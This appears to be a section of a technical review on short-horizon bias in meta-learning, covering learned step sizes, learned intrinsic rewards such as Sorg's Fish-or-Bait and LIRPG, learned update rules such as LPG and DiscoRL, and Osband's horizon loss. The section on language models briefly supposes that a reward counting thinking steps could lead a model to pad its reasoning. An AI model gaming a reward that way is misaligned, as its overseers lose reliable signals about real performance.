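Xu and colleagues' main experiments do not vary the interval, so they cannot show whether a longer one would have done better. Workers compared scores about every 0.4 hours on the puzzles and every 1.1 hours on one of the agent tests, or roughly 80 to 165 comparisons per worker. In Chebykin and colleagues' classification experiments, 100 rounds were enough to make every variant too greedy.

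Selection was gentler here, however. Workers could change only if they were in the bottom quarter and trailed the best worker by a set margin. Those with a moderate gap kept their weights and got new settings, and only a larger gap led to copying. Selection was cautious partly because scores were noisy. The puzzle validation set had 229 problems with two answers each, so a single score had a standard error of about two percentage points. Acting only on large gaps prevents many accidental replacements and gives slow-starting settings longer to improve.

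The late fall in the population's learning rate on the puzzles could be a well-timed decay or a greedy one. A separate experiment on the mixed questions gives some evidence against a severe collapse. The researchers combined the population's final settings into one fixed configuration and used it to train eight new models. These models did not match the population, but they did better than the original independent runs, which would be surprising if selection had driven the learning rate far too low. The experiment used only the final settings, so it does not test whether the population reached them too early. Replaying the full schedule, as Dalibard and Jaderberg did on ImageNet, would test that directly.

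## Learned rewards: what a short outer horizon cannot teach

An outer loop can learn an agent's training reward instead of its step size. The reward influences where the agent goes and what it finds, and exploring usually hurts performance before it helps. An outer loop that stops scoring too early therefore measures the initial harm but not the later benefit. One early experiment measured how the best reward changes with the length of an agent's life. There is less direct evidence for rewards learned by following a meta-gradient.

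### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treated the choice of an agent's reward as a search problem of its own. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, writes it as

$$R^* = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal R}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,U(h) \mid h \sim M\langle G(R)\rangle\,\right].$$

The agent $G$ learns from reward $R$ in environment $M$, and $h$ is the history of its whole life. The designer scores $h$ with $U$ and looks for the best $R$ in a set $\mathcal R$. If $\mathcal R$ includes the designer's own reward, the best reward in the set does at least as well as that one. Since $U$ covers the whole life, this is the full meta-objective, with $K=T$.

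In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis attribute the benefit of a separate reward to the agent's limitations. One limitation is time, so the best reward can depend on how long the agent has to learn.

The best reward does not always depend much on the length of the outer horizon. In one of Singh and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned a point for every time step on which it was not hungry. It could eat only when it was not thirsty, but drinking earned no points. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions over lives of 75,000 steps. Every reward function that beat the best hunger-only one penalized thirst, and many of these were ahead throughout the agent's life. A much shorter test would therefore have favored some penalty for thirst too.

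### Fish or bait

Sorg's Fish-or-Bait experiment gives a different result. The agent moves around a 6-by-6 grid with an endless supply of worms in one corner and of fish in another. Eating a worm is worth 0.04 points to the designer, and eating a fish 1 point. To eat worms, the agent only has to stay in their corner. To get a fish, it must pick up a worm, carry it around some barriers without eating it, and then eat at the fish corner. The agent uses Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state, and it acts at random 10 percent of the time.

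Sorg searched a grid of possible rewards for eating a worm, eating a fish and eating nothing. The search covered lifetimes from 1,000 to 50,000 steps in increments of 1,000.

| Length of life | Best reward for a worm | Best reward for a fish |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 12,000 steps | Slightly positive | Zero |
| About 12,000 to 25,000 | Strongly positive | Strongly negative |
| 26,000 or more | Strongly negative | Strongly positive |

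In lives of medium length, the agent has time to learn to fish but not enough time afterwards to make up for the worms it missed. The best reward therefore penalizes fishing, although the designer values a fish 25 times as much as a worm. In longer lives, the best reward penalizes eating worms, because eating them would distract the agent from learning to fish.

Sorg also compared the learning curves for the rewards chosen at 25,000 and 26,000 steps. With the first reward, the agent soon ate worms steadily. With the second, it needed about 12,000 steps to learn to fish but was ahead by step 26,000. Sorg measured this reversal directly, and a rough calculation gives an estimate of its later effect. An agent that ate a worm at every step would earn 1,040 points in 26,000 steps. To match that in the 14,000 steps left after it learns to fish, the other agent must earn about 0.07 points per step,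 or one fish every 13 or 14 steps. If both agents continued at these rates, the agent with the reward chosen at 25,000 steps would be about 800 points behind by step 50,000.

The search scored complete lives and used no gradient, so a truncated gradient cannot explain the reversal. Only the score changed with the horizon. Sorg aimed to show that the best reward depends on the agent and the designer's goal, but the same data show short-horizon bias if we treat 25,000 steps as $K$ and 50,000 as $T$. The main limitation is scale, since the experiment used one small grid and each reward was three numbers.

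The lifetime at which the best reward switches to favoring fishing also depends on how fast the agent learns. When Sorg made the agent act at random more often, it had more trouble carrying a worm without eating it, and the switch came only at longer lifetimes. When the agent had to use the designer's own reward, with only a constant added to all three values, the switch came at about 40,000 steps instead of 26,000. A good learned reward thus shortens the time before fishing becomes worthwhile, but an outer loop can find that reward only by evaluating lifetimes long enough to include the gains from fishing.

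With an even shorter outer horizon, every candidate reward function may get the same score. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues gave an agent a life of 20,000 steps in a grid with two boxes, which contained food only in the second half of that life. They tested 54,000 reward functions. The best one penalized opening a box less than ordinary hunger (−0.01 instead of −0.05), so the agent practiced opening boxes while they were still empty and was ready when the food appeared. They did not repeat the search with a shorter horizon, but every reward function would score zero over the first 10,000 steps because there is no food to eat.

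### Looking one update ahead

Exhaustive search works for a reward made of three numbers but not for one computed by a neural network. In 2018, Zheng and colleagues introduced LIRPG (Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient), which learns such a reward with a meta-gradient while the agent trains. Let $J^{\text{ex}}$ be the expected return in the task's own reward, and $J^{\text{ex+in}}$ the return when the agent also receives $\lambda$ times the learned reward $r_\eta$. Higher is better for both. Each round makes two updates:

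$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\,\nabla_\theta J^{\text{ex+in}}(\theta),$$

$$\eta' = \eta + \beta\,\nabla_{\theta'} J^{\text{ex}}(\theta')\,\nabla_\eta \theta'.$$

The first changes the agent's policy $\pi_\theta$, which gives the probability of each action, and the second changes the learned reward. The two are linked by $\nabla_\eta\theta'$, the effect of the reward on the policy update. For an episode with states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$, it is

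$$\nabla_\eta\theta' = \alpha\lambda\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma^{\,i-t}\,\nabla_\eta r_\eta(s_i,a_i),$$

where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Multiplying by $\nabla_{\theta'}J^{\text{ex}}(\theta')$ gives a simple rule. The outer loop raises the learned reward for a step if making the actions up to that step more likely would increase the task return right after this update.

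This objective has $K=1$, so it evaluates the policy $\theta'$ but not the policies that later training could reach from it. The current $\theta$ also depends on earlier versions of the learned reward, but the derivative treats $\theta$ as fixed. If a reward sends the agent somewhere unhelpful now, and what the agent finds there improves its policy ten updates later, the meta-gradient includes the immediate drop in performance but omits the later gain.

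Zheng and colleagues save data in a way that further limits what the gradient covers. LIRPG reuses the episode that produced the update and reweights its actions to allow for the changed policy, whereas an exact version would run a new episode with $\theta'$ to measure its return. The mismatch should be minor after one small update, but states the agent did not visit in that episode contribute nothing directly to the gradient.

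LIRPG can learn to reward a move that leads to task reward much later in the same game, even though its training horizon is short. In the Atari experiments, each update used only five time steps from each of 16 parallel games, but a value network estimated the task return still to come in each game. LIRPG has no corresponding estimate of what the agent will learn from later updates.

LIRPG still worked well. Over 50 million steps, it beat an agent trained on the game score alone in all 15 Atari games tested, by more than 10 percent in nine of them. The comparison somewhat favors LIRPG, because Zheng and colleagues searched over two of its settings and reported the best results, while the other agent kept its default settings. They also tested LIRPG on five simulated robots that received their task reward only every 20 steps, this time without tuning the settings for each task. LIRPG helped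 on four and did worse on the fifth, Ant.

Zheng and colleagues measured these gains but did not vary the number of updates in the meta-gradient, so we can only infer from the equations that a longer unroll would have found better rewards. Like Raymond and colleagues' learned loss, LIRPG's reward keeps adapting during training, which probably limits the damage from a short horizon.

### When an exploration bonus pays

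The rewards in Random ABC, a small grid world from the same group's later work, give a numerical example of how far ahead the outer loop must look. In each episode, the agent walks to one of three objects and collects its reward. At the start of each life, the environment draws A's reward uniformly from −1 to 1, B's from −0.5 to 0, and C's from 0 to 0.5. These values stay fixed for the agent's life.

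Suppose that, without a bonus, the agent always goes to C and earns 0.25 per episode on average. An exploration bonus sends it to A in the first episode, where the average is zero. Afterwards it stays with A if A paid more than 0.25, and otherwise goes to C. A pays more than 0.25 with probability 3/8, and averages 0.625 when it does, so the return in every later episode averages

$$\tfrac38\times 0.625+\tfrac58\times 0.25 \approx 0.391.$$

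The bonus lowers task reward by 0.25 in episode one and raises it by about 0.141 in each later episode. The table gives the expected total task reward, excluding the bonus.

| Episodes scored | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 3.52 |
| 50 | 12.50 | 19.14 |

The outer loop favors keeping the bonus only when it scores at least three episodes. If it scores one or two, it removes the bonus, which lowers the return over a 50-episode lifetime by $\Delta\approx 6.6$, about a third of the total return with the bonus.

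Three episodes is optimistic, because a real learner rarely changes its behavior after one try. If the agent has to visit A for $m$ episodes before its policy adapts, exploring costs $c=0.25$ in each of them and gains $g\approx0.141$ in each episode afterwards. The bonus then pays only in lives longer than

$$m\left(1+\frac{c}{g}\right)\approx 2.8\,m$$

episodes. With $m=10$, the flip comes at 28 episodes. An outer loop that scored 20 would reject the bonus, although over 50 episodes it would raise the total from 12.5 to about 15.6.

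Discounting can have the same effect as a short horizon. If the outer loop discounts each successive episode by a factor of $\delta$, the gain from a single exploratory episode totals only $g\delta/(1-\delta)$ over an infinite lifetime. This exceeds the reward lost by exploring only if $\delta$ is greater than 0.64. Below that, the outer loop rejects the bonus however long the agent lives.

### Scoring a whole lifetime

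In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng and colleagues tried to learn rewards that encourage this kind of exploration. They trained one reward function across many lives, each with a new random policy and a newly drawn task, and scored it by the task return over the agent's whole life. The reward function is a recurrent network that reads the agent's entire lifetime history, so it can reward the first visit to A but not later ones. LIRPG's reward depends only on the current state and action, so it could not represent "try A once" even with a perfect meta-gradient, unless the state recorded earlier visits.

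The method unrolls only five of the thousands of policy updates that a life can include. The network that predicts the reward still to come, the lifetime value function $V_\phi$, is also recurrent and completes the score:

$$G_t \approx r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \cdots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n} + \gamma^n\, V_\phi(h_{t+n}).$$

Here $r$ is the task reward, $n$ is the number of steps observed, and $h_{t+n}$ is the agent's history up to that point. The value function learns from subsequent task rewards, including those in later episodes. If visiting A tends to lead to better episodes, the value function gives a higher estimate after a visit to A, and the meta-gradient strengthens the learned rewards that led the agent there.

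This extends the period the score covers, but the gradient still passes through only the last five updates. The method can credit an action with effects much later in the agent's life, but it can credit the learned reward for that action only if the reward influenced the policy within those five updates. A value function is one way to account for later training without differentiating through it. Another is to use bootstrapped targets, which come from training the learner further.

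Zheng and colleagues tested the method in four grid worlds. In Empty Rooms, the agent looks for a hidden goal that stays in one place for the agent's whole lifetime. Key-Box resembles Random ABC, but the agent must fetch a key before it can open one of three boxes. In Non-stationary ABC, A and C swap rewards every 250 episodes. In all four, the unroll was short compared with a lifetime.

| Environment | Episodes per life | Step limit per episode | Steps covered by five updates |
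|---|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | 200 | 100 | 40 |
| Random ABC | 50 | 10 | 20 |
| Key-Box | 5,000 | 100 | 80 |
| Non-stationary ABC | 1,000 | 10 | 20 |

In Random ABC, the learned reward led new agents to try A and C in the first episodes and then return to the better one, which was close to the best possible strategy. In Key-Box, agents trained on the task reward alone never learned to open a box, while those with the learned reward explored almost optimally. In Non-stationary ABC, the learned reward turned negative a few episodes before each swap. This made the agent less committed to the object that was about to become bad, and the agent adapted faster after the swap. Because the benefit came after the swap, an outer loop that scored only the episodes before it would not have trained the reward to do this.

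To test whether scoring the learned reward over the agent's whole lifetime mattered, Zheng and colleagues replaced the lifetime return with the return of the current episode. The lifetime return worked better in Random ABC, Non-stationary ABC and Key-Box. They report no such advantage in Empty Rooms, which makes sense because searching for the goal can already increase the return within an episode. This ablation is the most direct evidence here that a reward learned by meta-gradient is worse when it is scored over too short a period. Restricting the reward network's input to the current time step also hurt performance badly, so scoring over a lifetime is of little use if the reward cannot depend on what the agent has already tried.

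The experiment shows what is lost by ending the score at the end of an episode. It does not show how much is lost by computing the gradient through only five updates, because the number of unrolled updates was not varied. Zheng and colleagues make the same criticism of two methods for learning update rules, calling the methods' objective "myopic" because it covers only one episode.

Even their lifetime score discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of an immediate one. Random ABC has episodes of at most 10 steps, so its discount factor per episode is at least 0.90, well above the 0.64 needed in the example. Key-Box draws its rewards from the same ranges but allows 100 steps per episode. If episodes there took more than about 44 steps, the discount factor per episode would fall below 0.64, and even a single exploratory episode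 would not raise the score. Since the learned reward did encourage exploration, the agents presumably opened boxes faster than that. In a larger world with longer episodes, the same discount factor per step could remove the incentive to explore.

### Rewards scored at the end of training

Recent theory tends to go to the opposite extreme and treat the outer horizon as unlimited. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) both score a reward by the policy that is optimal under it, as if the agent had trained for as long as necessary. This avoids short-horizon bias in the definition of the problem, but it can be wrong for an agent with limited time. In Fish-or-Bait, such a score would favor fishing even when the agent lives for only 20,000 steps and learning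 to fish is a mistake. An exploration bonus also would not raise the score by making learning faster.

Other methods score the policy that training actually produces. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores a reward by the trained policy's performance in separate validation environments. This guards against rewards that suit only the training environments, but the length of each training run still sets the horizon. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two-level methods as useful when a designer's hints may be unreliable, because the outer loop can check them against the true task return. If the check comes too early, however, a hint that helps slowly will look harmful.

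*EvoNav* (2026) uses a language model to write reward functions for robot navigation. It filters candidates with formulas that need little compute and with small trial policies, then trains full policies from scratch for those that remain. It states openly that this works only if rewards that rank highly in the early tests also rank highly after full training, and it checks this by measuring how well the rankings from successive stages agree. The check is sensible, but it can miss a reward that starts slowly and would have won after full training, because the filter may discard that reward before the last stage.

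A learned reward can disappoint for reasons other than a short horizon. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), an evolutionary search called CMA-ES found an intrinsic reward that scored 0.707, compared with 0.610 for the best one from random search. The search tested each candidate on three random seeds per task. On ten fresh seeds, all three CMA-ES finalists scored lower, by 0.096 to 0.179, and all three random-search finalists scored higher. Picking the highest of many noisy scores would explain the drops but not the rises, which may come from the change of seeds. Testing on more seeds would help with this problem but would not correct short-horizon bias.

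### Language models

For language models, the evidence on outer horizons is mostly indirect. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) searched 50 candidate rewards, which it added to basic rewards for correct answers. The best was based on the number of thinking steps. Such a reward could plausibly help at first but do harm later if the model learned to pad its reasoning. Ranking the candidates at a single length of training would not reveal this change.

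*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026) describes MeRLa as a two-level method in which an inner loop trains the language model and an outer loop adjusts an added reward. In the published algorithm, however, the meta-learning phase trains the added reward to score preferred responses above rejected ones without updating the language model, so the outer horizon is zero updates. The algorithm then freezes the added reward and trains the language model with it.

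MeRLa raised an 8-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, from 84.3 to 90.8 percent. This result suggests the added reward is useful, but it cannot show whether a reward tuned on short training runs stays useful in long ones. Chu also pushes the added reward toward a form meant to leave the optimal policy unchanged. That guarantee applies to what an agent learns with unlimited training, but Fish-or-Bait shows that the best reward for a limited agent may discourage the optimal behavior.

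*MAGE* (2026) comes closer to testing the horizon, although its rewards are designed by hand. It trains language agents that attempt a task over several episodes, and compares three ways of rewarding them. One rewards the agent for its improvement over the previous episode, and gave success rates of 91.4 percent on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and 100 percent on WebShop, a simulated online store. Another rewards the agent for each episode's return, without passing credit between episodes. This also helped, but final results were lower on average.

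A longer horizon was not enough by itself. When MAGE rewarded each episode's return and passed credit between episodes, the agent reached 89.8 percent on ALFWorld but barely improved on WebShop. One possible reason is that summing returns penalizes a poor exploratory episode even if later ones recover. Rewarding each episode's improvement over the previous one avoids this penalty, because without discounting the improvements sum to the last episode's return minus a starting value. In the Random ABC example, a score based only on the last episode would favor the exploration bonus from the second episode onward, while the summed return favors it only from the third.

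## Learned reinforcement-learning losses that know how much training is left

A learned reward changes what an agent pursues, but the agent still learns from it with an algorithm that people designed. An outer loop can learn the algorithm too, by training a neural network to compute the agent's loss or the targets of its updates. Such a network could in principle learn to encourage exploration early in training and caution near the end. To do that well, it needs an input that indicates roughly how much training is left, and the outer loop has to optimize it for the agent's performance at the end of training. A method can provide this input without optimizing for final performance.

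### Learned Policy Gradient

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) introduced Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), the first method to learn a complete reinforcement-learning update rule. In each state $s$, the agent outputs a policy $\pi$ and a prediction vector $y$ of 30 positive numbers that sum to one. In most hand-designed algorithms, the agent would predict its future reward, but LPG does not specify what $y$ means, and the outer loop learns how to use it.

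The rule is a recurrent network that reads 20 steps of the agent's experience backward, from last to first. At each step it receives six inputs:

- the reward
- whether the episode ended
- the discount factor
- the probability the agent had given to the action it took
- the prediction vector for the current state
- the prediction vector for the next state

It never sees the state or the action itself, so one rule can train agents in unrelated environments. It outputs a number $\hat\pi$ and a target vector $\hat y$, and the agent's weights move in the direction

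$$\Delta\theta \propto \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\hat\pi \;-\; \alpha_y \nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(y_\theta(s)\,\|\,\hat y\big)\right].$$

A positive $\hat\pi$ makes the action more likely, and a negative one less likely. The second term pulls the agent's prediction toward the target. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two are, and $\alpha_y$ sets the strength of the pull.

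Predictions help only after a delay, because a better target $\hat y$ changes $y$ at one update and $y$ can then improve $\hat\pi$ at a later one. Many of the training agents were tables with separate entries for policy and predictions. For those agents, unrolling a single update would not show whether $\hat y$ helps.

LPG's stated objective is the agent's return at the end of its lifetime, but memory limits forced Oh and colleagues to unroll only five updates at a time. Each update used 1,280 steps, 20 from each of 64 copies of an environment. Lifetimes ranged from 1 million to 30 million steps, or about 780 to 23,000 updates, so each unroll covered at most 0.6 percent of a lifetime. The outer loop scored the agent after each window and then moved to the next, the same greedy, segmented procedure as before. As in LIRPG, a value function estimated the rewards beyond the window, but only those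 the current policy would earn.

Two other parts of the method, which Oh and colleagues added for stability, probably offset some of the short-horizon bias. First, a separate search picks the agent's learning rate and $\alpha_y$ from a short list by the return at the end of whole lifetimes. This partly protects the learning rate, but LPG can still shrink $\hat\pi$, which has much the same effect as a smaller step. Second, the outer loop gives the rule a bonus for keeping the agent's policy random, which favors exploration even when exploration lowers the return five updates later.

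LPG learned from 15 toy environments, mostly small grid worlds, and beat A2C, a standard hand-designed algorithm, on most of them. When applied to 57 Atari games, it outperformed humans on 14 but did worse than A2C overall. In Yars' Revenge, agents settled too early on a poor policy. A short horizon could have caused this, but so could many other things, and the experiments did not vary the number of unrolled updates.

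### DiscoRL

DiscoRL is LPG's much larger successor. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), the project page for an article in *Nature*, describes a "meta-network" that defines the loss for both the policy and a set of predictions with no preset meaning. As in LPG, the outer loop follows a meta-gradient, but it is averaged over a large population of agents in more complex environments. The team learned one rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and a second, Disco103, on those games plus two other collections. The rules matched or beat the state of the art on several benchmarks and also worked in games that neither had been trained on, such as NetHack and Sokoban. Performance rose with the number and variety of training environments and with the amount of experience.

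According to a small-scale replication by Gaspard (2026), *GREMLIN*, DiscoRL's training agents had lifetimes of 20 million to 200 million steps, and learning Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 of Google's TPU cores. Disco57 reached its best version after about 600 million steps per game, which is only three of the longest lifetimes or thirty of the shortest.

Gaspard also trained small new agents with the released Disco103 for 4 million steps on six tasks. Disco103 scored higher than DQN, a classic hand-designed algorithm, on two of them (874 to 409 on Qbert and 441 to 389 on Seaquest) and lower on the other four. This is a harsh test because 4 million steps is a fifth of the shortest agent lifetime in DiscoRL's meta-training, and a rule that has learned to give up early progress for later gains may score poorly when training is short. But Gaspard's agents were also much smaller than DiscoRL's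 and read the game's memory instead of the screen, so the short training is only one possible reason for the lower scores.

Disco103 has a memory that persists from one agent update to the next, which could in principle help it track how far training has progressed. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) tested this memory on a simple ball-catching task. Agents finished with a normalized score of 0.97 when the memory worked as usual, 0.79 when it was reset to zero after every update, and 0.95 when it was frozen after the first 400 updates. Most of the benefit therefore came from what the memory had stored early on. If the rule were using its memory mainly to track training progress, freezing it should have lowered the score more.

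Even an exact count of the steps taken so far would not show how many remain, because lifetimes range from 20 million to 200 million steps. An agent at step 19 million could have anywhere from 1 million to 181 million left.

### Giving the rule a deadline

In *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Jackson, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave learned rules the missing information about how much training is left. Their version of LPG receives two more inputs, $n/N$ and $\log N$, where $n$ is the number of environment steps the agent has taken and $N$ is the total number in its life. The first input is the fraction of the life that has passed, and the second distinguishes a long life from a short one.

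They also replaced the meta-gradient in the outer loop with evolution strategies (ES), which randomly perturbs the rule's weights, trains agents with the perturbed versions and moves the weights toward the versions that did better. Because ES doesn't need to store the unroll, each version could train an agent for its whole life and be scored on the agent's final return.

To test what the new inputs contributed, Jackson and colleagues also trained ordinary LPG with ES. The outer loop scored both rules on whole lifetimes, but only the time-aware rule received information about how much training was left. It reached a higher final return on unseen grid worlds at every training length tested. On one task with sparse rewards, it reached the maximum in an eighth of the steps. Adding a hand-made learning-rate schedule to ordinary LPG made no significant difference, so the advantage seems to involve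 more than a well-timed decay in the learning rate.

The rule had learned to give up early performance for a better final score. At any given step, an agent with a long training budget usually scored lower than one with a short budget, then later passed the short-budget agent's final score.

### From optimism to caution

A second, simpler design shows most clearly how the rule uses the deadline. PPO, a widely used algorithm, collects experience with one policy and limits how far the new policy may move from it. Learned Policy Optimization (LPO) replaces that fixed limit with a small neural network, and Jackson and colleagues added $n/N$ to its inputs. They trained this network with ES on one game, a simplified Space Invaders, always for the same number of steps.

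At the start of an agent's lifetime, the learned rule makes optimistic updates. When an action has turned out better than expected, the rule keeps making it more likely, without limit. When an action has turned out worse than expected and has already become much less likely, the rule makes it more likely again. On average, the rule also raises the probability of whatever action the agent tried, which keeps behavior varied. By the end of the lifetime, these effects have reversed. The rule now limits how much more likely it makes actions that turned out better than expected, keeps making worse-than-expected actions less likely without limit, and pushes the policy toward more consistent behavior.

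This resembles the best schedules on the noisy quadratic, which keep the step size high for most of the run and remove the noise in the last few updates. If only the final policy counts, random behavior is not penalized before the end, and the agent can still discover useful things through it.

The time-aware LPG rule adjusts when agents reduce their randomness according to the length of their training lifetime. With more training steps ahead, agents kept their behavior random for longer and made smaller updates on average. Ordinary LPG reduced randomness on the same schedule regardless of lifetime, so it could do well on long lifetimes only by doing worse on short ones.

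The LPO version, trained on lifetimes of 10 million steps, also worked on longer runs. It beat both PPO and ordinary LPO on a wide range of tasks, including simulated robots that trained for 50 million steps, though it often passed PPO only toward the end. Because $n/N$ always runs from zero to one, the schedule scales to runs of any length. The robot test changed the environment and several other settings along with the length, and used three random seeds, so it shows that the schedule can still work after a large change but not how much the length alone matters.

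### Is truncation to blame?

Jackson and colleagues then trained the time-aware LPG rule with the older method, meta-gradients through five updates. Its final return was lower at every training length, and it showed no consistent sign of adapting to that length. The size of its updates changed with $n/N$, but in nearly the same way in short and long training runs. Jackson and colleagues attribute the failure to the short-sighted objective and suggest that truncated training may be unable to discover far-sighted algorithms.

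The comparison cannot establish this by itself, because switching to ES changed several things at once:

- **The score.** ES used the return at the end of life, while the meta-gradient version used the return after each window of five updates.
- **The gradient.** Backpropagation through a learning agent can be very unstable, and the original LPG needed several extra terms to train at all.
- **Smoothing.** ES improves the average score over many slightly perturbed rules. This evens out a jagged surface on which an exact gradient might be useless, even one computed over a whole lifetime.
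- **The weighting of tasks.** Jackson and colleagues tested perturbations in pairs on the same task and kept only which of the two did better. Every task therefore counted equally, whereas tasks with large returns can dominate a meta-gradient.

The meta-gradient version was worse even at the shortest lifetime, which hints that truncation was not the only problem. If it were, the gap between the two versions should shrink as lifetimes get shorter, because five updates then cover a larger share of each one. However, even the shortest lifetime may have been far longer than five updates.

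Jackson and colleagues did not run two useful controls. The first would run ES with the same perturbations and pairing but score each rule after five updates. If the rule stopped adapting to the length of the agent's lifetime, neither the optimizer nor the smoothing could be responsible for the difference. The second would compute meta-gradients through much longer unrolls to test whether backpropagation can find a far-sighted rule when the score covers a longer horizon.

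Part of their explanation doesn't need an experiment, however. Suppose two agents have identical weights, but one has ten updates left and the other has 10,000. Under any given rule, both will perform equally well five updates from now. A score taken then can't give an advantage to a rule that treats them differently, whichever optimizer uses the score. Truncation is therefore enough to prevent a rule from learning to adapt to the time remaining. It is unclear whether the meta-gradient version would have learned to do so if scored over a longer horizon, or whether instability would have prevented that too.

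Knowing the length of life $N$ could still help a greedy rule a little, because $n/N$ and $N$ together give the number of steps the agent has taken, which roughly indicates how well trained it is. The meta-gradient version seems not to have used even this information. Either its outer loop failed to find an improvement that would have raised the short score, or the agent's predictions already contained the same information.

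### Knowing the horizon without being scored at it

In the two-direction quadratic, we can vary a learned rule's input and how it is scored separately. Suppose half of all runs last 20 updates and half last 1,000, and the rule picks one fixed step size for each run. The rule may or may not receive the run's length $T$, and the outer loop may score every run either after 20 updates or at the run's end.

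| Rule receives $T$ | Outer loop scores | Step size, short runs | Step size, long runs | Final loss, short runs | Final loss, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | After 20 updates | 0.13 | 0.13 | 5.01 | 3.89 |
| Yes | After 20 updates | 0.13 | 0.13 | 5.01 | 3.89 |
| No | At the end | 0.93 | 0.93 | 5.25 | 1.21 |
| Yes | At the end | 0.13 | 1.07 | 5.01 | 1.16 |

Giving the rule the run length as an input has no effect if the rule is scored after 20 updates, because long and short runs are the same up to that point. Scoring it at the end of the run removes most of the damage to long runs, even without that input, but makes short runs slightly worse. With both the input and end-of-run scoring, the rule picks the best fixed step size for each run length.

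Moving the short window along the run would not help, because $T$ appears nowhere in the formula for the greedy step size.

An input indicating how much training is left is more useful when the rule can vary its step size within a run. The earlier schedule that made only the last ten updates greedy did better than any fixed step size. A rule can reproduce that schedule for runs of any length only if its input indicates when the last ten updates begin.

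Jackson and colleagues tested all four combinations except the first. The rule that was given the deadline and scored on full-length runs did best, as it does here. A score can also include later results without a complete run, by using the lifetime value function that Zheng and colleagues used for learned rewards.

### A loss with the horizon written in

*Planning to Learn* (Osband, 2026) derives the dependence on remaining time by hand instead of learning it. Its loss for ordinary classification changes as the remaining training time decreases. The method uses no unroll and no outer loop that differentiates through training.

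A classifier's expected accuracy is the probability $p$ that it gives to the correct label, averaged over examples. This quantity is smooth, so gradient ascent can increase it directly. Yet when Osband trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet this way, expected accuracy reached only 4.2 percent, while training on the usual cross-entropy loss, $-\log p$, raised it to 62 percent.

The two losses weight examples differently. Let $z=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ be the log-odds of the correct label, so that $p=\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training on either loss increases $z$ on every example. Expected accuracy weights each example by $p(1-p)$, the immediate gain in accuracy per unit increase in $z$, while cross-entropy weights it by $1-p$, the accuracy the example could still gain. An example at $p=0.01$ gets almost no weight from expected accuracy because a small increase in $z$ barely changes $p$, although many such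 increases could raise $p$ nearly to 1.

Osband's horizon loss counts only the improvement that the remaining training could bring. Imagine that all further learning went to one example and raised $z$ steadily by a total of $H$. Adding up the error along the way gives

$$C_H(z)=\int_0^H\left[1-\sigma(z+s)\right]ds=-\log\sigma(z)+\log\sigma(z+H),$$

and the loss is

$$L_H(z)=\frac{C_H(z)}{1-e^{-H}}.$$

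Its weight on an example is $\sigma(z+H)\,(1-p)$, the error that remains times the probability of the correct label after $H$ more units of progress. As $H$ goes to zero, the loss becomes $1-p$, the expected error, and the weight becomes $p(1-p)$. As $H$ goes to infinity, the loss becomes cross-entropy. Here are the weights for an easy and a hard example:

| Remaining horizon $H$ | Weight at $p=0.9$ | Weight at $p=0.01$ |
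|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.099 | 0.069 |
| 5 | 0.100 | 0.594 |
| Infinite | 0.100 | 0.990 |

The hard example overtakes the easy one at $H=\log 11$, or about 2.4. Below that, there is too little training left to rescue it.

Suppose a simplified model has 8 units of progress to divide between one example at $z=4$ and another at $z=-8$. The best plan gives all 8 to the second example. By Osband's formula, a greedy loss that follows the gradient of expected accuracy captures only about 7 percent of the available gain. Cross-entropy has the opposite problem, because it concentrates on the examples furthest from success, including those that the remaining training cannot fix.

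In a real network nobody knows how much progress is left, so Osband estimates it from the step sizes still to come,

$$H_t=\kappa\sum_{t'=t}^{T-1}\alpha_{t'},$$

where the constant $\kappa$ converts step size into progress. With a constant step size, $H_t$ falls in a straight line to zero.

The table gives the share of ImageNet test images that ResNet-50 classified correctly after 30 passes through the training data. The middle row shows the result for a cruder plan that trains on cross-entropy and switches to expected accuracy for the last tenth of the run.

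| Loss | Constant step size | Cosine decay |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 67.4% | 70.5% |
| Cross-entropy, then expected accuracy | 66.7% | 71.2% |
| Horizon loss | 69.6% | 71.1% |

The horizon loss gained 2.2 points with a constant step size and 0.6 with a decaying one, so some of its benefit may overlap with that of step-size decay. Osband notes that the experiments do not separate the effect of a better division of learning from that of a change in the effective step size. Under cosine decay, the crude switch did as well as the formula, so shifting toward expected accuracy late in training seems to matter more than the exact form of the shift.

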